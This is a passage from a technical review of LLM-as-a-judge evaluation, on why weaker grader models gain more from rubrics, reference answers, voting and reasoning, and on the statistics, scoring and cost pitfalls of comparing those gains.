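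Wrong references also occur in practice. GPT-4 wrote 40 reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

Lin's experiment supports the same explanation. When Lin removed the official answer as well as the criteria, reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. The graders could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but on questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread in scores shrank to about a third.

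Reasoning effort also mattered more without the official answer. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores then differed from the consensus under the full rubric by an average of 14.3% of full marks at low effort and 11.4% at high effort. With the official answer, this gap between effort levels was about half as large. The low-effort version therefore gained more from the answer, but only by about 1.5% of full marks. Only five of the 12 questions clearly separated the answers, and no person graded any of the answers.

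A grader must still be able to use the knowledge it receives. Reference answers helped the two larger Qwen3 models but slightly lowered the accuracy of the smallest. A grader may also disregard a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that graders often ignored the new reference. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched what the grader had already learned, so the graders could evidently follow the grading procedure.

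### A poor threshold

A prompt that shifts graders' thresholds can help a lower-scoring grader more than a higher-scoring one, even when both have the same ability. For example, two graders with the same discrimination (d′ = 1.5) have balanced accuracies of 72% and 77% if the first is too lenient (c = −0.75) and the second has a neutral threshold (c = 0). A prompt that raises both thresholds by 0.75 takes the lenient grader up to 77% and the neutral one down to 72%. Similarly, a prompt that makes graders more lenient can help a low scorer that is too strict while hurting a neutral grader.

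The strict prompt produced this pattern on RuVerBench's coding transcripts. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the limited capacity of smaller models. Limited capacity could make scores less stable, but it doesn't explain why the strict prompt raised the two weakest models' scores and the flexible prompt lowered them, while a poor threshold could explain both changes.

Other experiments have directly shown that a prompt or an earlier conversation can move the threshold, but not that such shifts cause the difference in gains between weak and strong graders.

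### Noise

A grader that gives different verdicts on different runs loses accuracy to chance. A clearer prompt might make its verdicts more consistent, but so would voting across several runs, which adds no instructions. The gain from voting therefore shows how much a grader can improve from less noise alone.

If each of three independent votes is correct with probability *p*, the majority is correct with probability 3p² − 2p³. The gain over a single vote is

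p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The gain is the earlier factor *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by 2*p* − 1, which is zero for a grader that guesses and negative for one that is usually wrong. The gain peaks at 9.6 points when *p* is about 79%. Noise reduction should therefore help a grader that is fairly good but inconsistent, and make a grader worse on items it usually gets wrong.

Peng and colleagues found that voting raised scores on research reports and raised them more on coding transcripts. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. Further votes did little, since they can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

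In Jayarao and colleagues' test, combining verdicts raised each Qwen3 model's average accuracy by less than two points, while built-in reasoning raised it by about ten. Most of the benefit of reasoning must therefore have come from something other than steadier verdicts. When Lin gave GPT-5.6 Luna a full rubric, higher effort did make its grading steadier, halving the standard deviation between repeated gradings from 8% of full marks to 4%, but the average scores stayed the same.

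These experiments test noise reduction by voting and by reasoning. Whether rubrics help weak graders by making them steadier remains an open question.

### Instructions that are too long

Every explanation so far allows weaker graders to gain more. The overload explanation predicts the reverse, because a weak model given long instructions may apply only some of them or fail to return its verdict in the required form. Thakur and colleagues proposed this explanation for their trivia test. It also fits Biskupski and Kleber's results, in which most of the smaller finalists did better with simpler prompts. In both studies, however, the longer prompts also changed what the grader was told to do.

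A more direct test changes only the grader's load. Peng and colleagues did this by putting several criteria into one call, and *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the resulting loss of reliability "rubric interference". Strong graders were also affected, including GPT-4.1 in the chat test of Pan and colleagues. These tests show that overload is real, but not that it affects weak graders most.

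In Biskupski and Kleber's format check, the smallest models were not the only ones to make formatting errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large commercial model, left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in its verdicts. The researchers kept it by making their software more tolerant of such errors.

Even among small models, a larger model can be worse at following the required format. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested two versions of Rubric-RM, a model trained to choose between answers with a rubric. On one set of questions, 63% of the 4-billion-parameter version's replies were readable, compared with 40% of the 8-billion-parameter version's.

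### Ability that the verdicts don't show

A model may give a wrong verdict because it never worked out the right one, or because it did but failed to express it. A better prompt can draw out the right verdict only in the second case. Xie and colleagues looked for this hidden ability in four sizes of Qwen3.

The task was to decide whether an answer to a science question met one criterion of a rubric. The researchers read the model's judgement in three ways. They had it write "yes" or "no", they compared the probabilities it gave to those two words, and they trained a *probe*. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the label from the numbers inside the model as it finishes reading the prompt, without changing the model. GPT-4o supplied the labels for training and testing.

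The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The last column gives the macro-F1 of written verdicts after the researchers fine-tuned the model on GPT-4o's verdicts.

| Model | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Probe | Written verdict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.708 |
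| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.642 |

The 1.7B model's probe was right far more often than the 8B model's written verdicts. Of 4,518 decisions, only the probe was right on 33.0%, and only the written verdict was right on 7.8%.

Most of the errors in the written verdicts were passes that should have been fails. For example, one answer said only that stars release energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, but the criterion also required it to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The written verdict was a pass, while the probe correctly classified the answer as a fail.

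A stricter threshold would not have been enough to fix this, even though it looks like leniency. The reported error rates and F1 scores imply that the written verdicts passed roughly nine in ten of the unmet criteria and slightly more of the met ones. That corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2, compared with about 2.0 for the probe. A grader that passed everything would have scored a macro-F1 of about 0.38, not far below the 0.443 of the written verdicts.

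Format errors explain little either, since only about 3% of the written verdicts appear to have been unreadable. The yes/no probabilities, which involve no written reply, did no better than the written verdicts for the 1.7B model. For the 4B model, they recovered about two-thirds of the gap between the written verdict and the probe. They recovered about the same share for the 1.7B model on the study's other dataset, which covers general questions. So how easily one can extract the information depends on both the model and the task.

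The gap between probe and written verdict was larger for the two smallest models than for the 8B model on both datasets. If prompts could close that gap, they would help the small models more. Fine-tuning closed part of it, and the 1.7B model gained the most on both datasets, 0.265 on science and 0.384 in weighted accuracy on the general questions. The 0.6B model gained less, and the 8B model gained little or got worse. The gain was again largest for a model that was able to learn the task but had not already mastered it.

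Hidden ability may not explain the whole gap. The probe was trained on thousands of GPT-4o's labels, so it reflected GPT-4o's standard, which the prompt did not contain. Its cut-off was also chosen on development data, while the cut-off for the yes/no probabilities was fixed. A probe on the 1.7B model's first layer already reached 0.738. A single layer does very little processing, so some of the probe's success probably comes from simple cues in the wording of the criteria and answers.

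Those cues can't be specific to the original answers, because when the researchers added answers from two other models, the same probe still scored 0.741, compared with 0.394 for the written verdicts. Using the probe as a training signal also raised a model's rubric score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.232 to 0.643. In a blind comparison, a person preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 72 of 100 questions.

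The study shows that a small model can hold more information than its poor verdicts reveal. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* also uses such information by reading ratings from internal signals. Xie and colleagues compared ways of reading the model, not grading strategies in the prompt, so their study doesn't show that a rubric, an example or a request for reasoning would bring that information out. One could test this by training a probe on each model and measuring how much each prompt narrows the gap between the probe and the model's verdicts.

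## Testing whether one model gained more than another

Suppose a rubric raises a small model's accuracy by 8 points and a large model's by 4, and each gain has a standard error of 3.5 points. (The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gain and the gain on an unlimited supply of similar items.) These results are not good evidence that the small model gained more, even though its gain is statistically significant (p = 0.02) and the large model's is not (p = 0.25). The difference between the gains is 4 points, with a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points, and chance alone would often produce a difference this large (p = 0.42).

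Separate tests can disagree even when the true effects are identical. *p value variability and subgroup testing* gives the example of two groups that respond equally to a treatment. If each has a 50% chance of showing a significant effect, exactly one will show it half the time. Even very different p-values can come from similar effects. In the blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman compares p = 0.005 with p = 0.2. If these come from two identical experiments, the results differ by only 1.5 standard errors, and the standard error of that difference is 1.4 in the same units.

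The mistake is common in other fields. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that studies of whether a treatment affects males and females differently tested the difference directly only 29% of the time.

### Estimating the difference

To compare two gains, both models should grade the same *n* items with both prompts. For item *i*, let a_i be 1 if model A grades it correctly with the baseline prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let a′_i be the same for the new strategy. With b_i and b′_i for model B,

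d_i = (a′_i − a_i) − (b′_i − b_i).

The average of d_i is the difference in gains. Its standard error is the standard deviation of d_i divided by √n. This extends the method that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for comparing two models' scores. Testing both models on the same items makes the comparison more precise, because d_i is zero for any item that the strategy corrects for both models.

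Published papers rarely include item-level verdicts, but a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rough estimate of a gain's standard error without them. On many tests, the difference between two models' scores on the same items has about the same standard error as one score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of items. The rule comes from pairs of different models. One model's verdicts under two prompts probably agree more than two models' verdicts do, so the rule may overstate the standard error of a gain.

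At 80% accuracy on 500 items, the rule gives a standard error of 1.8 points for a gain. If the errors in the two gains are independent, the difference between the gains has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the difference must be about 5 points to be significant. A study needs about 1,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, which is more than many of the studies described earlier used.

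With enough items, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tests, 67% of the graders differed significantly from the human ratings, but only 7% had an average error of more than 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. A study should report the size of the difference and its margin of error as well as the p-value.

### A bootstrap, step by step

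The formula for d_i works for accuracy, but balanced accuracy isn't a simple average over items. The bootstrap handles such scores by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test's own items:

1. For each item, collect the human label, the four verdicts and the item's source, such as the transcript it refers to.
2. Draw sources at random until there are as many as in the original test, allowing repeats. Keep every item from each source drawn, with all four of its verdicts.
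3. Calculate the four scores on this sample, then the two gains and the difference between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the 2,000 differences as the standard error, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as the 95% interval. If the interval excludes zero, the test supports a real difference between these two models.

Resampling whole sources matters because a model often gets items from the same source right or wrong together. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all paraphrases of a question together when resampling.

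The bootstrap works poorly with very few items. If a category has 18 items and three should fail, about 4% of bootstrap samples will contain no failing item, and balanced accuracy is undefined in those samples.

### The noise in RuVerBench's prompt test

Reruns can't show how much the choice of items affects the results, but Peng and colleagues published label counts that allow a rough estimate for the coding subset used in their prompt test.

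One fifth of the 843 coding items is about 169. For plain accuracy near 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 169), or 3.3 points. Balanced accuracy is less precise because half its weight falls on the few failing items. If the subset has the same mix as the full set, about 140 items should pass and 29 should fail. For a grader that is right on 75% of each group,

SE = ½ × √(0.1875/140 + 0.1875/29) = 4.4 points.

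The benchmark's overall score is even less precise, because planning makes up only 11% of the subset but 25% of the score. The table is based on the assumption that each type has the same share of failing items.

| Type of criterion | Items | Failing items | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 64 | 11 | 7.2 |
| Planning | 18 | 3 | 13.7 |
| Tools | 23 | 4 | 11.9 |
| Rules | 64 | 11 | 7.2 |
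| Average of the four | 169 | 29 | 5.2 |

The standard error of a change between two prompts depends on how many verdicts differ between them. If a share *q* of verdicts differs among both passing and failing items, the standard error is at most about 12 × √q points. The next table compares three values of *q* with the 12 changes that Peng and colleagues report for coding (six models, two prompts).

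| Verdicts that change | Standard error | Smallest significant change | Changes that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 7.4 | Strict: Qwen3.5-27B (+11.8), Kimi K2.6 (−9.2), gpt-oss-120b (+8.5). Flexible: DeepSeek V4 Flash (−8.1) |
| 20% | 5.4 | 10.5 | Strict: Qwen3.5-27B |
| 30% | 6.6 | 12.9 | None |

Wang's rule gives 5.2 points, close to the middle row. The top row can't apply to Qwen, because changing 10% of verdicts can't raise the score by 11.8 points. Even Qwen's gain is weak evidence by itself. If 12 independent changes had no real effect, at least one would still look significant nearly half the time.

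The difference between weak and strong graders is clearer. If the errors are independent, the 21-point difference between Qwen and Kimi under the strict prompt is significant whether 20% of verdicts change (a standard error of 7.6 points) or 30% do (9.3 points).

Using all six graders gives a similar result. The three weakest gained 7.7 points on average and the three strongest lost 4.9, a difference of 12.6 points with a standard error of about 4.4. The trend is therefore probably real for these graders and this prompt, even though most of the individual changes could be noise. The standard errors may be somewhat larger than estimated, because the 843 items come from only 210 coding tasks. With the flexible prompt, the two groups' average changes differed by only 1.9 points.

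The test on research reports is more precise, with about 323 items and a more even mix of labels. At 90% accuracy, Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for a change. Only Kimi's 4.0-point loss under the strict prompt is significant. The lack of a clear trend on reports is therefore not just a result of a small sample.

### Different wordings of the same strategy

There are many ways to word a rubric or a request for reasoning. If a study tests only one wording, its results don't show how much of the gain comes from the strategy and how much from that wording. Grading more items doesn't solve this problem.

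*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 graders 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction. It also repeated each wording to subtract the disagreement that occurs when a grader runs the same prompt twice. Rewording lowered agreement by a further 5.7 percentage points on whether a statement was true, 4.5 points on which response was better and 3.4 points on which passage was more relevant.

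It lowered agreement by 18.1 points on 1-to-5 ratings of a summary's coherence. About three-fifths of that loss disappeared when the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", so the number of possible answers explains much of the loss.

Larger graders weren't consistently more stable. On relevance, rewording reduced stability by only 0.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, compared with 3.2 for the 8-billion version and 3.6 for the 32-billion version. These figures measure how often verdicts change, not how much accuracy changes. If a new wording corrects ten verdicts and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same.

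*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found larger effects in a test of only ten questions. It ran two OpenAI models 20 times with each of two prompts and compared the majority verdicts. The majority verdict differed between the prompts on two questions for GPT-4o mini and on three for GPT-4.1 mini. But one prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so wording may not be the only cause.

When comparing two models' gains, the main concern is that a prompt's wording may suit one model better than the other. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this effect on a safety benchmark with three graders. The average effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the estimated score, but differences in how each grader responded to each wording accounted for 12.4%. Wordings can therefore look equally good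 on average across graders even if each favours a different grader.

If *s* is the standard deviation of d_i, *w* is the standard deviation of the difference in gains across wordings, and a study uses *V* wordings, then roughly

SE² = s²/n + w²/V.

Suppose the first term gives an error of 1.8 points with 1,000 items, and *w* is 4 points. With one wording, the total standard error is 4.4 points. Using 10,000 items reduces it only to 4.0, but using five wordings with the original 1,000 items reduces it to 2.5. A study should therefore test several wordings of both the baseline and the new strategy, use the same ones for every model, and report how much the results vary between them.

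### When the scoring method causes the sensitivity

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the replies. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt wordings. On a science test, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across wordings when it was scored by the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, but only 0.5 points when another model judged whether its written answers were correct.

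Messing gives a similar example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that wording mattered even when graders chose from a few fixed labels, so scoring doesn't explain everything. They also point out that when a model scores replies, we still don't know how sensitive that model is to its own prompt.

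*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on answering questions rather than grading. Changes that kept the meaning, such as typos and extra spaces, accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. That figure is an upper bound because each condition ran only once, so it includes random variation. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by about a point or less for seven of the eight main models, but GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, so which model counts as "weaker" can depend on the prompt.

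### Choosing the best prompt

Reporting only the best of several prompts exaggerates the gain. Suppose *K* prompts are equally good, and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The best score will be too high by an average of

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where each Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Messing uses this formula to estimate how much developers can raise a model's leaderboard score by submitting many versions and publishing only the best. The multiplier is 1.16 for five prompts, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. If σ is 3 points, the best of 20 prompts will look about 5.6 points better than it is. A researcher who tries 20 prompts on a small model and one on a large model could therefore find a difference in gains that doesn't exist.

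Trying the same number of prompts on each model doesn't fully remove the bias from picking the best one, because scores near 50% are noisier than scores near 100%. With 100 items, accuracy has a standard error of 4.9 points at 60% and 2.2 points at 95%. Picking the best of ten prompts could therefore inflate the weaker grader's score by 7.5 points and the stronger one's by 3.4. The real effect is usually smaller because prompts tested on the same items share much of their error, but it still tends to favour the weaker grader.

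Revising a prompt after reading its mistakes on the test items causes the same problem, and the number of versions tried is harder to count. In both cases, the remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of items and measure the gain on another. The RAND study's prompt optimiser avoided this bias by learning from artificial examples instead of the test items.

A prompt tuned on one model may also suit that model better than others. If a researcher refines a rubric on a large model and then tries it on a small one, the large model has an advantage. The baseline prompt can have a similar bias. This may be true of RuVerBench's default coding prompt, which Peng and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark, OctoBench.

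There are two fair ways to compare models. One is to fix a set of prompts in advance and give them all to every model, to see which models gain from the same instructions. The other is to tune prompts separately for each model, with the same number of attempts and the same tuning items, and then test the chosen prompts on new items. This shows how much each model can gain from a given amount of tuning.

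Fixing the analysis in advance also gives researchers less room to make choices that favour a particular result. Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed their main measure and their test for an effect before the full experiment. They set some other thresholds about 70 minutes after recording the first grader's full results, and they state which ones.

### Choosing models with low baseline scores

A low baseline score is partly bad luck, so the model will usually do better on a second test even if the new prompt has no effect. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Suppose models' true scores average 78 with a standard deviation of 5, and measurement error also has a standard deviation of 5. A model that scores 68 has a true score of 73 on average, so on a fresh set of items it will seem to gain 5 points from a prompt that does nothing. If both tests use the same items, the false gain is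 smaller because some of the bad luck repeats.

This could explain part of the RuVerBench result, but probably not all of it. Qwen and Kimi were 10.3 points apart with the default prompt. Even if that whole gap were luck and disappeared on the second test, it would account for only about half of the 21-point difference in gains.

Researchers can avoid the problem by ranking the models on one set of items and measuring their gains on another. They should also use separate baseline runs for the ranking and the gain.

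Conclusions about small models in general also require testing several models from different developers. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* tested three models from one company and concluded that the task affected stability more than the choice of grader did. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that claim after testing 25 graders. In the new version, treating models from the same developer as related made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and two of the four tasks no longer clearly showed an effect above the paper's 2-point threshold.

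### Percentage points, errors removed or log-odds

Even with no measurement error, whether one model gained more than another can depend on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose two graders each assess 300 items, and a new prompt raises the weaker one from 180 correct to 210 and the stronger one from 270 to 280.

| Measure of gain | Weaker grader (60% to 70%) | Stronger grader (90% to 93.3%) | Who gained more |
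|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10.0 | 3.3 | Weaker |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 33% | Stronger |
| Log-odds | 0.44 | 0.44 | Equal |

Percentage points are the best measure when the number of correct grades matters, since the weaker grader now gets 30 more items right and the stronger one only 10. The share of errors removed is more useful when someone has to find and correct the remaining mistakes. Log-odds, which account for limited room to improve, are better for testing whether the prompt works differently on the two models.

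Log-odds are also less precise near 100%, because they depend on a small number of errors. With 300 items, the standard error of a single score's log-odds is 0.12 at 60% accuracy and 0.19 at 90%. Researchers should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report the raw scores, so readers can calculate the results on other scales.

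## Cost, ties, unreadable answers and doubtful labels

The way a study scores its graders can produce a difference in gains that is far too large to be due to chance. Scoring may explain part of the difference found in a comparison of three price tiers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### Three price tiers of GPT-5.4

In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) tested the full model and two cheaper versions, mini and nano. Lail works for Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools. The test used 1,753 RewardBench 2 questions on factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, exact instructions and safety. Each has four answers, only one of which is right. The grader wrote a short explanation for each answer and then scored it from 1 to 10. It succeeded on a question if the right answer got the highest score. Built-in reasoning was off throughout.

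The simplest strategy left the prompt alone and averaged several scores for each answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Grader | One score | Average of 2 | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 8 | Gain from 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 71.4 | 19.1 |

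The weaker tiers clearly gained more from repetition, and the order is the same in log-odds (0.55, 0.73 and 0.82).

Changes to the prompt showed no such pattern. Lail added one sentence about what to look for, worded differently for each category of question. For mathematics, Lail told the grader to focus on valid reasoning and an accurate final answer. With eight scores averaged, this criterion added 2.1 points for the full model and 2.3 for mini, and the 0.2-point difference is well within the margin of error. Lail didn't test it on nano. With a single score, it added 3.0 points for the full model. These gains depend on knowing each question's category, so in ordinary use someone would have to sort the questions first.

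Lail also tried adding a scored example, consisting of another question, an answer and the score GPT-5.4 had given it. With a single score per answer, this raised the full model's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points, depending on the version. With eight scores per answer it made little difference, as the four versions reached 81.0% to 81.7%, against 81.5% without an example. Adding an example to the criterion lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for the full model and 2.3 points for mini.

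### How much of the gain came from ties

Lail counts a tie as an error. With one score per answer, the full model had 353 ties on 1,729 questions. Averaging eight scores per answer reduced ties to 77 on 1,730 questions.

Lail doesn't define these ties exactly. If they are ties for the highest score, the full model picked the right answer on 90% of the untied questions with one score (1,240 of 1,376) and on 85% with the average of eight (1,410 of 1,653). Averaging didn't necessarily make the grader worse, because the second group includes close calls that were ties with one score. The gain came from breaking ties, which fell by 276, while wrong picks rose from 136 to 243.

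An alternative is to share the credit. If two answers tie and one of them is right, the grader gets half a point, which is what tossing a coin would earn on average. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%, so if each tie earns an average credit of *c*,

gain = 9.8 − 16.0 × *c* points.

The right value of *c* depends on how many answers tie and how often the correct answer is among them. The table assumes the same *c* for one score and for eight.

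| Assumption about ties | *c* | One score | Eight scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tie is an error | 0 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 9.8 |
| All four answers tie | 0.25 | 76.8% | 82.6% | 5.8 |
| Two answers tie, and one is right in 80% of cases | 0.4 | 79.9% | 83.3% | 3.4 |
| Two answers tie, and one is always right | 0.5 | 81.9% | 83.7% | 1.8 |

Shared credit for ties is the better rule when the user has to pick an answer anyway, but counting ties as errors makes more sense if a person has to settle each one. Xie and colleagues gave half credit for ties when they used their probe to rank pairs of answers.

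The paper gives no tie counts for mini and nano, so it is unclear how much of their larger gains came from ties. With half credit for ties, nano's gain would also shrink to 1.8 points if the share of its questions ending in ties had fallen by about 35 percentage points. That is possible, since 48% of its questions counted as errors with one score. But the second score, which should break many of the ties, brought the full model 57% of its total gain and nano only 45%, so nano may have benefited more from the noise reduction that further scores bring. Lail has published the raw scores, so anyone could check.

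### Comparing prompts at equal cost

A longer prompt costs money that could instead pay for more samples or a larger model, so a fair test gives each option the same budget.

Researchers can measure what a prompting strategy uses in tokens, computation or money. Tokens are easy to count, but a token from nano takes less computation than one from GPT-5.4. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters in use, but the number of parameters is often unknown. Price reflects what users pay, but it can change quickly. When Lail ran the tests, GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which makes a long rubric fairly cheap compared with long written reasoning.

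The provider charged for the input only once when it returned several scores, so eight scores cost five times as much as one. Lail's figures imply that *k* scores for each of a question's four answers cost the full model about

$0.0057 + *k* × $0.0076.

The table lists the main options by price.

| Grader | Scores averaged | Criterion added | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
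| nano | 1 | No | 52.3% | $1 |
| nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | $6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | $13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | $14 |
| mini | 8 | No | 79.2% | $15 |
| mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | $16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | $66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | $70 |

For the full model, the criterion added 3.0 points and raised the cost by about 5%, while a second score added 5.6 points and raised it by 57%. The criterion gives more improvement per extra dollar, and users can combine the two.

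At about $15 per 1,000 questions, mini with eight scores does much better than GPT-5.4 with one, but this advantage might disappear if ties earned half credit. The current scoring rule favours mini because averaging removes most ties. Under half credit, a single score from GPT-5.4 would reach 81.9% even without the criterion.

Lail also tried calling the full model more times on the answers where mini's scores varied most. This reached 74.9%, well below mini with eight scores, at about $22 per 1,000 questions, though the test had only about 340 questions.

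Another way to save money is to check all the criteria in one call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared this with one call per criterion for two graders, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b. Using a single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller grader more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric, while gpt-oss-20b changed much less. This is some evidence that checking many criteria at once affects weak graders more, although the comparison covers only two graders.

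Cutting grading time can also shorten training by much less than expected. When Xie and colleagues used graders to train another model, an 8-billion-parameter grader that wrote its verdicts needed 25.0 hours of grading time and a 1.7-billion-parameter probe needed 2.3. The complete training runs differed much less, at 11.2 and 8.9 hours, because many grading calls ran at the same time and the rest of the training took just as long with either grader.

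### Unreadable answers

A program has to find the verdict in the grader's reply. When it can't, the researchers must decide whether to count the reply as wrong, drop it or ask again.

Replies can be unreadable for several reasons. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), more than half of each grader's failures were scores written out in words or replies that hit the token limit before giving a score. These failures made up under 3% of replies. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes graders that broke the required format, repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or refused to answer. Some returned correctly formatted but empty replies, which are harder to notice.

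Smaller models often give more replies from which a program cannot extract an answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this for models answering multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, extraction failed for 47% of replies from the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, 16% from the 8-billion version and 6% from the 70-billion version. But in the Apertus family the larger model did worse, with a failure rate of 12% at 70 billion parameters and under 5% at 8 billion.

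A prompt that only fixes output formatting can appear to improve a weak grader's judgment. Suppose two graders each assess 100 answers, and the new prompt adds only "End with PASS or FAIL on a separate line."

| Grader and prompt | Readable | Correct | Accuracy, unreadable counted as wrong | Accuracy, readable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, baseline | 80 | 56 | 56% | 70% |
| Weak, new prompt | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |
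| Strong, baseline | 100 | 85 | 85% | 85% |
| Strong, new prompt | 100 | 85 | 85% | 85% |

The weak grader gains 14 points and the strong one gains nothing, but neither gets better at judging. The gain is still useful to someone who needs a verdict on every answer, though a better extraction program might produce the same gain.

If *r* is the share of readable replies and *a* is the accuracy among them, with r′ and a′ for the new prompt, the gain splits into two parts:

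r′a′ − ra = a(r′ − r) + r′(a′ − a).

The first part comes from formatting and the second from better verdicts. The split is approximate because unreadable replies may be more common on hard items. Once those replies become readable, accuracy among readable replies can fall even if the grader's judgment hasn't changed.

How researchers score unreadable replies can reverse the ranking of two graders. Xie and colleagues tested two sizes of Rubric-RM on pairs of answers to general questions. With unreadable replies counted as wrong, the 4-billion-parameter version had an accuracy of 32%, against 23% for the 8-billion version. Among readable replies only, the 8-billion version led by 57% to 51%. Studies should report both figures and the share of replies that were readable.

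Mistakes in the extraction program can be harder to spot because every reply appears readable. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched for the word "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every "incorrect" verdict as "correct". A 1.5-billion-parameter model then appeared to answer every trivia question correctly. The researchers noticed the error because they had already read some of the model's wrong answers.

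### Refusals and token limits

A refusal may reflect a model's safety training more than its ability to grade. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked graders which of two passages was more relevant to a question about COVID-19 research. Claude Haiku never refused, but in 1,000 calls a Claude Sonnet model returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 badly formatted replies. Sonnet's formatting failure rate was 22.4% among the calls it attempted, and would be 41.7% if refusals were counted as formatting errors.

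Dropping refusals can also bias a comparison, because a new wording may change which items the grader refuses. If the new prompt makes the model refuse the hardest items, its accuracy on the items it answers will rise. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude models had answered under both wordings, and the results barely changed. Lail made a similar check because the provider's content filter had blocked different questions under different prompts. On about 1,710 shared questions, accuracy for the full and mini models changed by at most 0.2 points. A comparison on shared items still leaves out the items that at least one grader refused.

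A token limit that leaves room for a number may cut off a reply that explains the number first, which can make reasoning look harmful. This will affect graders that write long replies the most. Lail's limit of 4,096 tokens was probably high enough, since the prices imply that the full model's replies averaged only about 125 tokens. Lail also retried unreadable calls up to three times, so formatting probably explains little of the gains in that study.

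### Human disagreement and label errors

People disagree most on subjective questions. In the rating tests of Vaugrante and Hagendorff, Krippendorff's alpha between the human raters was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. Yet with the long prompt, the graders reached 0.941 against the average human toxicity ratings. This doesn't show that they rate toxicity better than people do, because an average of 15 ratings is much steadier than a single one. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of *m* raters from the agreement α between individuals:

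reliability = mα / [1 + (m − 1)α].

With 15 raters and an alpha of 0.68, the result is 0.97. So a grader can agree with the average rating far more closely than individual raters agree with each other.

Wrong labels also hide part of a gain. Suppose a share *e* of pass/fail labels is wrong, at random. A grader whose true accuracy is *a* will then have a measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e) × a.

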